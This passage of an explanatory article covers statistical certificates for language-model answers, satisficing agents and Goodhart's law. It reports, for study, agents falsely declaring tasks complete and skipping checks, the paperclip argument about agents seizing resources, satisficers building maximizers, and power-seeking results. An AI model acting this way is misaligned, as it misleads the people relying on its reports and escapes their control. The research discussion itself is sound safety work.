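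3. An answer with probability u stays unseen through t draws with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. The procedure finds the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most δ/3, and uses it as an upper bound U on the probability of any answer that hasn't appeared. Dividing by u accounts for the number of such answers, because at most 1/u answers can each have a probability of u.

The procedure certifies the target once the gambler's wealth has reached 3/δ and L is above U. Testing only the runner-up is enough because no other observed rival has appeared more often, and betting against any of them would have left the gambler at least as rich. Requiring L to be above U rules out a more common answer that hasn't appeared yet.

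Suppose λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, so she needs $60. If the target has appeared 24 times in 40 draws and the runner-up 8 times, she has 1.5²⁴ × 0.5⁸, or about $66. By then U has fallen to about 0.14, well below the target's probability, so the procedure can stop. In practice it splits her dollar among several values of λ, because the best one depends on the unknown probabilities. This takes somewhat more draws. Even if every answer is the same, the procedure needs at least seven draws at 95% confidence, because with fewer it can't rule out a more common answer that has yet to appear.

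The number of answers sampled depends on the target's probability and its lead over the second most common answer, but not on how many different answers exist. Ota and colleagues tested this on ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room cases, with the open-weight model Qwen3-30B. Their procedure certified the target at least 98% of the time, after about 12 answers on average. A fixed-sample test based on the union bound certified it only 11% of the time, even with 256 answers or more. When they named the second most common answer as the target instead, none of the methods tested certified it more than 5.2% of the time.

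The guarantee doesn't cover a target answer that changes with the vote. A user who wants to certify the leading answer can draw a first batch of answers, name the most common one as the target, and then restart the procedure with fresh answers. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a procedure that follows the current leader can be as efficient.

### The most common answer can be wrong

Suppose we ask a model how a price changes if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The correct answer is "4% lower", but the model outputs "unchanged" 60% of the time and "4% lower" 40% of the time. A single answer is right 40% of the time, while a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three answers, 25% with 11, and only about 2% with 101. After roughly 200 answers, the procedure above would correctly certify "unchanged" as the model's most common answer, even though that answer is wrong.

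On hard problems, a wrong answer often gets more votes than the correct one. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, drew nine answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and on 27% for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer got at least six of the nine votes on 6% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and on 12% for Qwen2.5-7B.

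Better models have the same limitation. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) estimates that majority voting with unlimited answers from GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, would be 90% accurate on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The most common answer would therefore be wrong on about three problems, and sampling more answers would only make the vote more likely to select those wrong answers.

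Agreement is still useful evidence of correctness. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stopping rule that can refuse to answer when the votes are too spread out for its budget. On MATH problems, it refused about half the questions and got 82.5% of the rest right, a large improvement over answering everything. These results come from a version without a proven guarantee, because the certified version can't reach a decision with the 16 answers available per question. Neither version can detect when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

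Reward models aren't necessarily better at spotting such errors. Komiyama and colleagues compared several ways to choose among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each AIME problem. Majority voting was right 85.4% of the time. The best of the other methods, which included reward models and a language model acting as judge, was right 82.9% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that voting is better.

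### Two ways to stop a vote early

The stopping rule in *Best-of-∞* tests the answer with the most votes so far, so the user doesn't have to name a target answer. After each new answer, it computes a Bayes factor for how much better the votes fit the hypothesis that this leader is the model's most probable answer than the hypothesis that it isn't. The prior leaves some probability for answers that haven't appeared. Sampling ends when the factor passes a threshold or the budget runs out.

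On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of three answers under this rule to match the accuracy of always sampling ten, and about ten to match that of always sampling 100. Computing time fell by less, because the rule stops early mainly on easy questions, which tend to have short answers. Komiyama and colleagues prove only that the rule finds the mode as both the threshold and the budget go to infinity. A Bayes factor of 20 can limit false alarms to 5%, but that guarantee doesn't hold here, because the hypothesis changes whenever the leading answer does and the factor is only approximate.

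*MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different situation, in which a system starts hundreds of long chains of reasoning at once. At regular checkpoints, the system interrupts a copy of each unfinished chain and asks for its current answer. It aims to stop all the chains once the leading answer is almost certain to win the vote that would be held if they all finished.

Whether a lead is safe depends on how many chains might still change their answers. In the worst case, a chain that leaves the leader costs it two votes of its lead, one lost and one gained by the rival. A chain that leaves a third answer costs at most one, and a chain that leaves the rival adds at least one. The rule multiplies these costs by each chain's probability of switching and adds them up. It then adds a correction for chance, which for equal votes is

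√( 2A · ln(N/δ) )

where N is the number of chains and A is the number still running.

Suppose the leading answer has 300 of 512 votes and the runner-up has 150. If 100 chains are still running, of which 60 support the leading answer and 30 the runner-up, and each has a 20% chance of switching, the expected worst-case loss is 20 votes. With δ = 0.05, the correction is about 43. The total of 63 is less than the lead of 150, so the system can stop. If 400 chains are still running, with 240 for the leading answer and 110 for the runner-up, the total is about 170, which exceeds the lead, so the system has to continue.

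The guarantee requires the true switching probabilities. The practical version estimates them from 16 chains run to completion, drops the correction for chance, and assumes a less extreme worst case, so the proof no longer applies. In Chen and colleagues' tests with three models on three sets of competition problems, this version used 25–47% fewer tokens (the units of text a model generates) and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

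Their results also show why a stable lead isn't enough reason to stop. On one problem, 89% of chains initially gave the same wrong answer, and the correct answer took the lead only late in the process. A competing rule that stops when the leading answer hasn't changed for a few checkpoints cut one model's accuracy on one set of problems from 70% to 35%.

With a small fixed budget of votes, sampling can stop early without any estimate of probability. If the leading answer is six votes ahead with five left to count, the remaining votes can't change the result. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tests such an exact rule on multiple-choice questions with 16 votes each. The rule avoided 28% of the calls to the model and changed none of the results. An older heuristic avoided 41% of the calls but changed 0.3% of the results.

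The user gets these savings only if the provider follows the rule. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate more answers than the rule requires and charge for them, while making every extra answer look necessary.

### Certifying the error rate

Certifying how often answers are correct requires checking them against known correct answers. Li and Long do this for a whole "recipe", which includes the prompt, the number of answers, the way of choosing among them and any stopping rule. Developers typically try many recipes on the same test questions, look at the results repeatedly and report the best. Looking repeatedly creates the peeking problem again, and reporting the best adds the bias from picking a winner.

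Their certificate puts an upper limit on the chosen recipe's error rate on new questions. The calibration data are n questions with known answers, drawn independently from the same source as the future questions. The developer has to list the M recipes beforehand but can stop at any time and pick any of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every recipe satisfies

kl(observed error, true error) ≤ ( ln M + ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ) ) / n

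at every sample size. Here kl(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which grows as the two error rates move apart. The certified limit is the highest true error rate that satisfies the inequality.

The method belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes, but its guarantee is frequentist. The "prior" is a set of weights that the developer assigns to the recipes in advance. Equal weights produce the ln M term in the formula. If the weights are unequal, a recipe with weight w has ln(1/w) instead, so recipes with more weight get tighter limits. Badly chosen weights loosen the limits but don't invalidate them. The full theorem also covers random mixtures of recipes, and a second certificate of the same form limits their average cost.

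The table shows the results at 95% confidence. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and the held-out questions were not used to choose the recipe.

| Task and model | Calibration questions | Votes in chosen recipe | Error on calibration questions | Error on held-out questions | Certified limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, gpt-4.1-mini | 659 | 5 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.9% |
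| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 659 | 17 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500, gpt-4.1-mini | 250 | 5 | 28.0% | 29.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 250 | 9 | 30.0% | 26.8% | 49.1% |

The limits are loose, at roughly 1.6 to 2.8 times the held-out error. In the first row, the numerator of the formula is about 21.3. Choosing among recipes adds only ln 4, or about 1.4, to this numerator, while allowing sampling to stop after any question adds 13. Fixing the number of questions in advance would have lowered the limit from 10.9% to about 7.8%. Li and Long report that confidence sequences combined with a union bound were tighter than their own certificate on these tasks.

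Using more questions also tightens the limit. With four recipes, bringing the limit within twice the true error rate takes about 570 questions if that rate is 10%, and about 4,100 if it is 2%. Each question needs a known correct answer, which may be hard to get for the tasks where people most want help.

Ordinary error bars are narrower but unreliable after a search for the best recipe. Li and Long repeatedly split their data at random, chose the best recipe on one part, and computed a standard upper limit on its error that should be exceeded at most 5% of the time. When they chose from a broad range of recipes, the error on the remaining questions exceeded that limit in about 22% of splits. Their certificate held in all 12,000 splits.

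The same method can evaluate stopping rules. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, one rule stopped sampling when an answer was three votes ahead, or after nine votes. It was certified to have an error rate of at most 15.4% and to use at most 1,755 tokens per question on average. Always taking 17 votes lowered the certified error limit to 14.5% but raised the token limit to 5,458. The two rules had the same error rate on held-out questions.

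Like a certificate for a plan's mean score, this one doesn't guarantee the result in any single case. It also stops applying if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

| Method | What it is meant to establish | Basis | Strength of the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 299 answers | The answer is in the top 1% by score | Reward-model score | Proved at 95% confidence |
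| Adaptive best-of-N of Kalayci and colleagues | Another answer isn't worth its cost | Reward-model score | Theory for exponential scores, none for the version tested |
| CITE | An answer named in advance is the model's most common one | Agreement | Proved, whenever sampling stops |
| Best-of-∞ | The leading answer is the model's most common one | Agreement | Proved only in the limit of unlimited sampling |
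| MARS | The current leader would win the full vote | Agreement | Proved only if the switching probabilities are known |
| PAC-Bayes certificate of Li and Long | A recipe's error rate on similar questions is below a stated limit | Measured error on labelled tasks | Proved, whenever calibration stops |

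## Whether a "good enough" goal limits an agent's effort

The statistical procedures described so far can only run another evaluation or stop and report a result. An AI agent that the delivery company asks for a good enough routing plan may also be able to rent computers, rewrite the simulator or pay someone else to search. Whether a "good enough" goal limits the agent's effort depends on the kind of effort.

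- Evaluations made: how many options the agent tries and how often it runs each one. Comparing ten plans by equal sampling took 11,990 runs.
- Selection pressure: how much more likely the search makes some solutions than they were under the reference distribution. Keeping the best of 299 random plans makes any particular plan at most 299 times as likely as it was in a single draw.
- Resources used and changes made in the world: the money, energy, equipment and land that go into finding the solution and carrying it out.

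The amount of computation an agent uses can be a poor guide to how much it affects the world. A million simulated runs may cost a few dollars in electricity and change nothing outside the computer. But an agent that takes the first plan it draws, without comparing it to any others, could end up buying every van in the city.

Engineers largely decide in advance how much effort a fixed sampling algorithm will use. Equal sampling, for example, stops after 11,990 runs because the program has no way to continue. An agent that chooses its own means has no such limit unless its goal or environment sets one.

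### The agent that keeps counting paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a goal with an obvious end point can give an agent a reason to keep working forever. His example is an agent that has to make a million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, uses ten paperclips instead. The argument has four premises.

1. The agent maximizes expected value, and its goal is worth 1 if it has made the paperclips and 0 if it hasn't. The expected value is therefore the probability that it has succeeded.
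2. The agent is never certain. It knows about the paperclips only through sensors and memory, which could be wrong. In a passage that John Danaher quotes in a commentary for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, Bostrom writes that a sensible Bayesian agent would never give exactly zero probability to having failed.
3. Some further action always reduces the doubt. The agent can count again, make spare paperclips, or build a bigger computer to work out how it might be mistaken.
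4. Nothing else matters to the agent. The goal puts no cost on time, energy or anything people wanted to do with them.

Continuing therefore always has a higher expected value than stopping. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns more and more of its surroundings into equipment for a trivial task.

The fourth premise is the easiest to change. Suppose the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount adds 0.9 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If the agent's goal includes a penalty equivalent to 0.05 percentage points per recount, it recounts twice and stops, much as Weitzman's searcher stops opening boxes. With no penalty, it never stops. But the penalty has to be part of the agent's own goal and cover everything people care about, because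 an agent penalized for using electricity but not land will ignore how much land it uses.

*Superintelligence 12* mentions short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill as other ways to discourage an agent from committing large amounts of resources. Its readers proposed limits on energy and computing time. One reader suggested telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. Another replied that the agent could disturb the world before making the paperclips. If people might interrupt it and there is no penalty for delay, it could take control of its surroundings, build an extremely reliable factory, and then make exactly ten paperclips. A deadline of ten minutes would prevent most of that preparation, but many useful tasks take longer.

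### Stopping at 95%

Another reply is to reject the first premise. The agent doesn't have to maximize the probability of success; it could accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success.

The Arbital encyclopedia article *Mild optimization* considers an agent asked to paint one car pink. An agent that maximizes the probability of success prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance to one with a 0.999 chance, even if the first uses far more energy. Under a rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance, both plans are acceptable, but so is a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however much of the world it uses up. The rule allows the agent to stop early but doesn't require it to. According to Danaher, Bostrom makes the related point that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95% in a way that people would find natural.

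What an agent does with a "good enough" goal depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a satisficer as an agent that takes the first action above a threshold. If such an agent considers ordinary plans first, it will probably choose one, such as buying a can of paint, and stop. If it starts with the plans most certain to succeed, it may begin with an extreme one. According to the paper, satisficing probably won't be a cost-effective safety measure, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where more planning would be harmless.

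Arbital uses the term "mild optimization" for the behavior people want from an agent. An agent asked to paint one car, for example, would paint it and stop because it isn't trying very hard. This differs from having a low impact on the world, since an agent told to minimize its side effects might try as hard as possible to reduce them to zero, and so find any flaw in how its designers measured them. Arbital therefore recommends combining the two, so that the agent keeps its impact fairly low and doesn't search for ways to reduce it further.

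### How strictness increases effort

A smaller ε or δ requires more runs, but estimating one plan's mean to within 0.1 takes 185 runs at 95% confidence and only 956 at 99.999999%. Bostrom's agent behaves like a procedure with δ set to zero, which no number of runs can achieve.

However, that calculation covers only random variation between independent runs. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent's only camera is showing it paperclips that don't exist, counting a thousand times with the same camera can't remove that doubt. An agent that must be 99.999% sure needs other evidence, such as a second camera, and a still stricter standard may require something to check both cameras. As δ gets smaller, more evaluations eventually stop helping, and the agent has to use more resources or change more of the world.

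Setting the target too high can also keep an agent searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that scores each option by multiplying the option's share of past trials by how far its average reward is above or below the target. If an option beats the target, every trial raises its score, so the agent settles on it. If all options fall short, trying one often lowers its score, and the agent moves on to another. The paper shows that the agent then keeps exploring, even though it is only looking for a satisfactory option.

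### Satisficers that become maximizers

An agent that can rewrite its own program may not remain a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes this argument about an agent that is content once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine, for example because it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. In the same position, a maximizer therefore does at least as well on average, unless others punish it for being a maximizer.
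2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the work to that.
3. For an agent that can easily modify itself, the switch may be simpler than carrying out the original plan.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are about as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless designers ban every version of this move.

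The title overstates the argument. The three steps show that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers this to other acceptable actions. A commenter called BruceyB partly addressed this with an example in which becoming a maximizer is the only way to reach the target.

Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. She knows that she would take the nine, because they meet her target.

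| Sally's choice before the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Become a maximizer | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Staying a satisficer would give her an average of 8.5, which is below her target, while becoming a maximizer would give her exactly nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

The problem arises because Sally applies her target again after the toss, when the possibility of getting only eight no longer counts. If she could commit to a complete strategy beforehand, she could decide to refuse the nine. Armstrong replied that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. That is true in this game, but only because nine is the highest average available. If her target were 8.8, she could refuse the nine with a probability of 60%, which would give her an average of 9.6 after winning and 8.8 overall.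 A maximizer would always refuse. Another commenter pointed out that when several strategies reach the target, the agent still chooses among them in its original way.

### Capped goals and ties

Some commenters objected that Armstrong had defined satisficers badly. If Sally values paperclips only up to the ninth, prizes of nine and ten are worth the same to her, so she has no reason to switch.

Capping the value of an outcome also differs from setting a target for the average. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips gives an average of ten, so it satisfies Armstrong's agent even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The same gamble is nearly worthless to an agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth. But the capped agent is still a maximizer. It tries to make its chance of having at least nine paperclips as high as possible, so it has the same reason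 as Bostrom's agent to keep counting. Since the capped agent is already a maximizer and the agent with a target average tends to become one, Armstrong regarded the remaining disagreement as one about words.

Another objection to Armstrong's argument is that whether a satisficer rewrites itself depends on how it breaks ties. A maximizer rarely finds two actions exactly equal, but a satisficer often has many acceptable actions, and its target doesn't determine which one it takes. An agent that picks the action requiring the fewest steps might rewrite itself, while one that picks the most familiar action probably wouldn't.

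Choosing at random among good-enough outcomes doesn't necessarily make an agent safe either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximizer stays alive under four of the six. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 5 always survives under two and survives half the time under the other four. Averaged over all six, both agents survive two-thirds of the time.

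The lower standard doesn't change the average because two of the three outcomes require the player to stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for a broad class of "retargetable" decision rules, which are roughly those that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to a larger set by changing an input such as the values of the outcomes. Under most such inputs, the rule favors actions that keep more outcomes available, which they treat as a form of seeking power. This result concerns most goals in a collection, and designers don't choose goals at random, so it can't show that a particular satisficer will seek power. But it undermines the idea that a lower standard is enough to remove the tendency.

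Banning self-modification would not be enough, because an agent could build a separate maximizer that keeps working after the agent itself is satisfied. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer approves of remaining a satisficer but may also approve of becoming or building something else. Arbital suggests that building a second agent should count as mild only if that agent also optimizes mildly. It is hard to say exactly what such a rule should cover, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a target, and within the agent's own reasoning, choosing the highest-ranked solution may be as easy as choosing a random good one.

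### When the agent judges its own confidence

In the statistical procedures, engineers decide how to sample the test runs, and a formula converts the scores into a confidence level. An agent told to stop when it is 95% sure may control both steps. It could test a routing plan only on days with light traffic, or check only the parts of its work it expects to be correct. More runs like these would raise its confidence without providing the independent evidence the guarantee requires.

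An agent can also meet its standard by choosing not to check its work further. Suppose it is 96% sure that it has succeeded, and one more check would catch half of all failures. The check has a 2% chance of revealing a failure, and if it finds nothing, the agent's confidence rises to about 98%. An agent that wants the highest chance of success would run the check, provided it could fix what it found, but an agent that needs only 95% has no reason to. Armstrong gives a more extreme case in the comments on his post. If an agent must never let its expected score fall below the target, it can blind itself or switch itself off once it reaches the target, so that it can't learn anything that would lower its expected score.

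In experiments, language-model agents often stop checking their work too soon. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success after finishing a task. In the worst case, an agent based on Google's Gemini predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Agents told to look for bugs in the work tended to give the most accurate estimates, but they were still overconfident. An agent's stated confidence therefore depends on what evidence it looks for as well as on the quality of its work.

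*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that say a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it isn't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Some agents read information from the apps, changed nothing, and declared the task finished. False reports were more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed success after exploring very little.

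Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence estimates that matched whether it went on to complete the whole task (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*). In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed tasks at least as often as before. But even an average gap of 0.1 is twice the 5% error probability in a 95% certificate.

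### Aiming for a range

A satisficer has a minimum standard but no maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents agents that can have both. The user chooses one or more quantities to measure and specifies an "aspiration set" of acceptable average totals. In one example, the goal is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Averages of eight and twelve pieces both miss this goal.

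The agent needs a model that lists the possible states of its environment, the actions available in each state and the probability of every result. It uses this model to work out which average totals it can still achieve from each state.

1. Choose a candidate action, using any criterion the designers like.
2. If this action alone would miss the target, randomize between it and actions that pull the average in other directions, with probabilities that bring the average back into the acceptable set.
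3. After seeing the result, set a new target for the rest of the task, so that the overall average stays acceptable.

Sally's game shows how the targets change. Suppose she aims for an average of exactly 8.8. Before the toss, she can achieve any average from 8.5 to 9, and 8.8 is 60% of the way up that range. If she loses, her new target is 8, the only result still possible. If she wins, her new target is 9.6, which is 60% of the way from 9 to 10. This leads to the same strategy as before, refusing the first prize with 60% probability.

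Many strategies can hit a target, so Dima and colleagues use safety criteria to choose among them. One criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make its environment if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. A second is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. The agent can also prefer actions that make the total less variable.

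Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing these measures outright, because they are trying to avoid the unintended consequences of optimization. Instead, the agent chooses at random but gives safer actions a higher probability. They argue that a random acceptable action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. The Pac-Man example shows the limits of that argument, because if most acceptable actions keep the agent's options open, a random choice will usually do so too. Much of the safety therefore has to come from the safety criteria.

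The algorithm guarantees that the average totals will fall in the aspiration set whenever that is possible. The proof assumes a finite environment with known probabilities, in which the agent can never return to an earlier state. Individual results can still fall outside the set, so an agent asked for ten pieces of fruit could buy none half the time and twenty the other half. Designers can limit this by penalizing variability or by using the probability of an event as one of the measured quantities. For example, they could require at least a 95% chance of finishing the task and at most a 1% chance of damaging something.

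Designers could also limit the probability of success to between 95% and 97%, which would rule out Arbital's plan with a 0.99999999 chance. But that wouldn't necessarily limit the resources used, because the agent could carry out the same extreme plan 96% of the time and do nothing otherwise. Similarly, Sally could hit her target of 8.8 by turning herself into a maximizer with 60% probability. To limit resources, the designers have to measure them too, and the limit covers only the resources they thought to measure.

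The safety criteria are heuristics, with no proof that they prevent harm. Dima and colleagues also leave most questions about learning to future work. However, early experiments with a single measured quantity suggest that an agent could learn the values it needs instead of calculating them from a known model.

*Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, a post from SatisfIA, the project behind this research, assumes that engineers must write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. This excludes agents whose decisions come from a single trained network, as they do in many language-model agents. According to a footnote, an agent might still get others to maximize on its behalf, and a rule against this is outside the project's current scope. Armstrong's problem therefore remains unsolved for any aspiration-based agent that can build or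 direct other agents.

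## When the certified objective is only a proxy

Every search described so far, including one by an agent that aims for a range, works toward a score that someone chose to measure. That score is usually a proxy for the true objective, which is what people want. The delivery company's simulator measures punctuality, but the company also wants rested drivers and loyal customers. A reward model's predictions of what people prefer are sometimes wrong. Because a certificate covers only the proxy, its value depends on how much the proxy can differ from the true objective, and for which options.

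### If the proxy is never off by more than η

Suppose that the proxy score and the true score of every option differ by at most η, and that a certificate puts the chosen option's proxy score within ε of the highest. Then

chosen option's true score ≥ its proxy score − η

≥ highest proxy score − ε − η

≥ proxy score of the truly best option − ε − η

≥ true score of the truly best option − ε − 2η

The chosen option is therefore within ε + 2η of the true best. The error probability stays at δ because these steps involve no chance.

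With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the company can be sure that its plan's true score is within 0.2 of the best. No better bound is possible from these two numbers. Suppose plan A has a true score of 0.80 and a proxy score of 0.75, while plan B has a true score of 0.60 and a proxy score of 0.65. Then B is within 0.1 of A on the proxy, but its true score is 0.2 lower. More runs can shrink ε but not 2η.

The proxy's error, which is at most η, counts twice because the proxy can be too low for the best plan and too high for the chosen one. An error that all plans share does no harm, since a proxy that is 0.3 too high for every plan still ranks them correctly. For a threshold certificate, the error counts only once, because a plan whose proxy score reaches 0.7 has a true score of at least 0.7 − η, but a shared error counts in full. For a top-1% certificate, the plan's true score is at most 2η below the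 cutoff for the true top 1%, though its true rank can still be poor if many plans have nearly equal scores.

It is hard to establish a bound η that holds for every option. The company can check a sample of plans, but the bound has to hold for the plan the search chooses, and a search on the proxy favors plans whose proxy scores are too high.

### A small average error gives no such protection

A list of 10,000 solutions could contain one that scores 1.0 on the proxy and −100 on the true objective, while each of the others gets the same score on both, at most 0.9. The proxy's average error would then be 101/10,000, or about 0.01.

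With a tolerance of 0.05, a solution needs a proxy score of at least 0.95, and only the bad solution qualifies. Any valid procedure must then select it with probability at least 1 − δ, so requiring more confidence makes the bad outcome more certain. With a tolerance of 0.15, any solution that scores at least 0.85 qualifies, so the procedure may pick a harmless one. But the usual rule is to recommend the option with the highest average, which is still the bad one.

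Most ways of grading the proxy would miss this. It ranks 99.98% of all pairs correctly. A random check of 299 solutions would miss the bad one, and so find no errors, 97% of the time. Mean squared error gives more weight to rare large errors, and here it is about 1, which is large enough to cause alarm. But if the bad solution had a true score of 0 instead of −100, the mean squared error would be only 0.0001, and the certified solution would still be worthless.

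A low enough average does help, since on this list an average error below η/10,000 guarantees that no single error exceeds η. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves results of this kind for agents trained on learned rewards. For a given distribution of test data, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a small loss of true reward. For any fixed level of error, however, there are realistic data distributions under which the trained agent can still do very badly. The paper finds similar problems when training uses the common safeguard of penalizing the agent for moving away from its original behavior.

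*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-N sampling can go further wrong as N grows. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the language model's own answers. For every N, there are problems in which the chosen answer falls short by an amount on the order of e√N. In these problems, all of the error is on a fraction 1/N of the answers. The reward model can overrate those answers by e√N while its root-mean-square error stays at e, and N draws include at least one of them about 63% of the time. If e = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible shortfall is around 0.1 with 100 answers and around 1, the whole scale, with 10,000.

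Drawing too few answers also causes a loss, because the good ones may not turn up. The best N balances the two losses, but it depends on e and on how rare good answers are. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible in practice to know at what N the harm begins, especially for a single prompt. They propose an alternative that limits how much more likely any answer can become, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, but its best setting depends on the same two unknowns.

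*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is more favorable to best-of-N. It measures success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh one from the same model. If the reward model seldom ranks a pair of answers wrongly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure, although too large an N still does harm. But win rate ignores the size of a loss, so a score of −100 counts as no worse than one just below average. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ranking error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average true reward. The optimality result is therefore reassuring when chat answers differ only slightly in quality, but much less so when one answer could be disastrous.

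### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people rely on it to control the outcome. Applied to optimization, Goodhart's law predicts that raising a proxy will at first improve the true objective and later make it worse. If the delivery company pays dispatchers for punctuality, they may at first plan better routes and later turn down distant customers.

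In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high total reward, and the agent's rule for choosing them is its policy. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counted less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and training moves the point in that direction. The possible points form a solid with flat sides.

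In two dimensions, a proxy is like a faulty compass. A walker in a fenced field wants to get as far north as possible, but her compass points 60° east of north. At first, every 100 meters she walks takes her 50 meters north. Then she reaches a fence that runs 30° south of east. Every 100 meters along the fence still takes her 50 meters in the direction the compass points, so she keeps going, but it also takes her 50 meters south.

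If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, optimizing the proxy increases the true reward at first. Each new constraint the optimizer reaches then turns its path further from the proxy's direction, so continued optimization becomes more likely to reduce the true reward. When the angle is small, few constraints can turn the path toward lower true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They made ten proxies for each true reward by mixing it with an unrelated reward in different proportions, so some proxies were nearly perfect and others nearly useless. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure counts drops of any size and depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often drops occur with the rewards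 engineers use. It does show that the pattern can occur in examples that weren't constructed to produce it.

### Stopping when the proxy's gains slow down

If the walker knows that her compass is off by at most θ, she can work out when to stop. Walking at an angle ψ to the bearing gains her cos ψ meters on the compass per meter walked. In the worst case, north is ψ + θ away from her direction. She can lose ground only if this exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos ψ < sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule for an agent is to stop before the first step at which

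gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ · ‖R‖

Here ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. For θ = 60°, the walker needs at least 87 meters of compass progress for every 100 meters she walks. Along the fence she would make only 50, so she stops when she reaches it. If the proxy's gains only ever slow down, as they do under steepest ascent, no other stopping point on the agent's path has a better worst case.

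In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most of the others would have kept rising. If the walker's compass had been exact, for example, following the fence would have been right. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

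The guarantee holds only if θ is large enough. A walker who believes her compass is off by at most 20° requires only 34 meters of progress per 100, so she follows the fence south. In the worst case, an agent with too small a θ does as badly as one with no stopping rule, while too large a θ only makes it stop sooner. Engineers might estimate θ from the data used to learn the reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward. Like η, though, the angle is sensitive to rare errors that an average hides. In the list of 10,000 solutions, if the ordinary scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the angle is about 77°.

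### When more answers make the result worse

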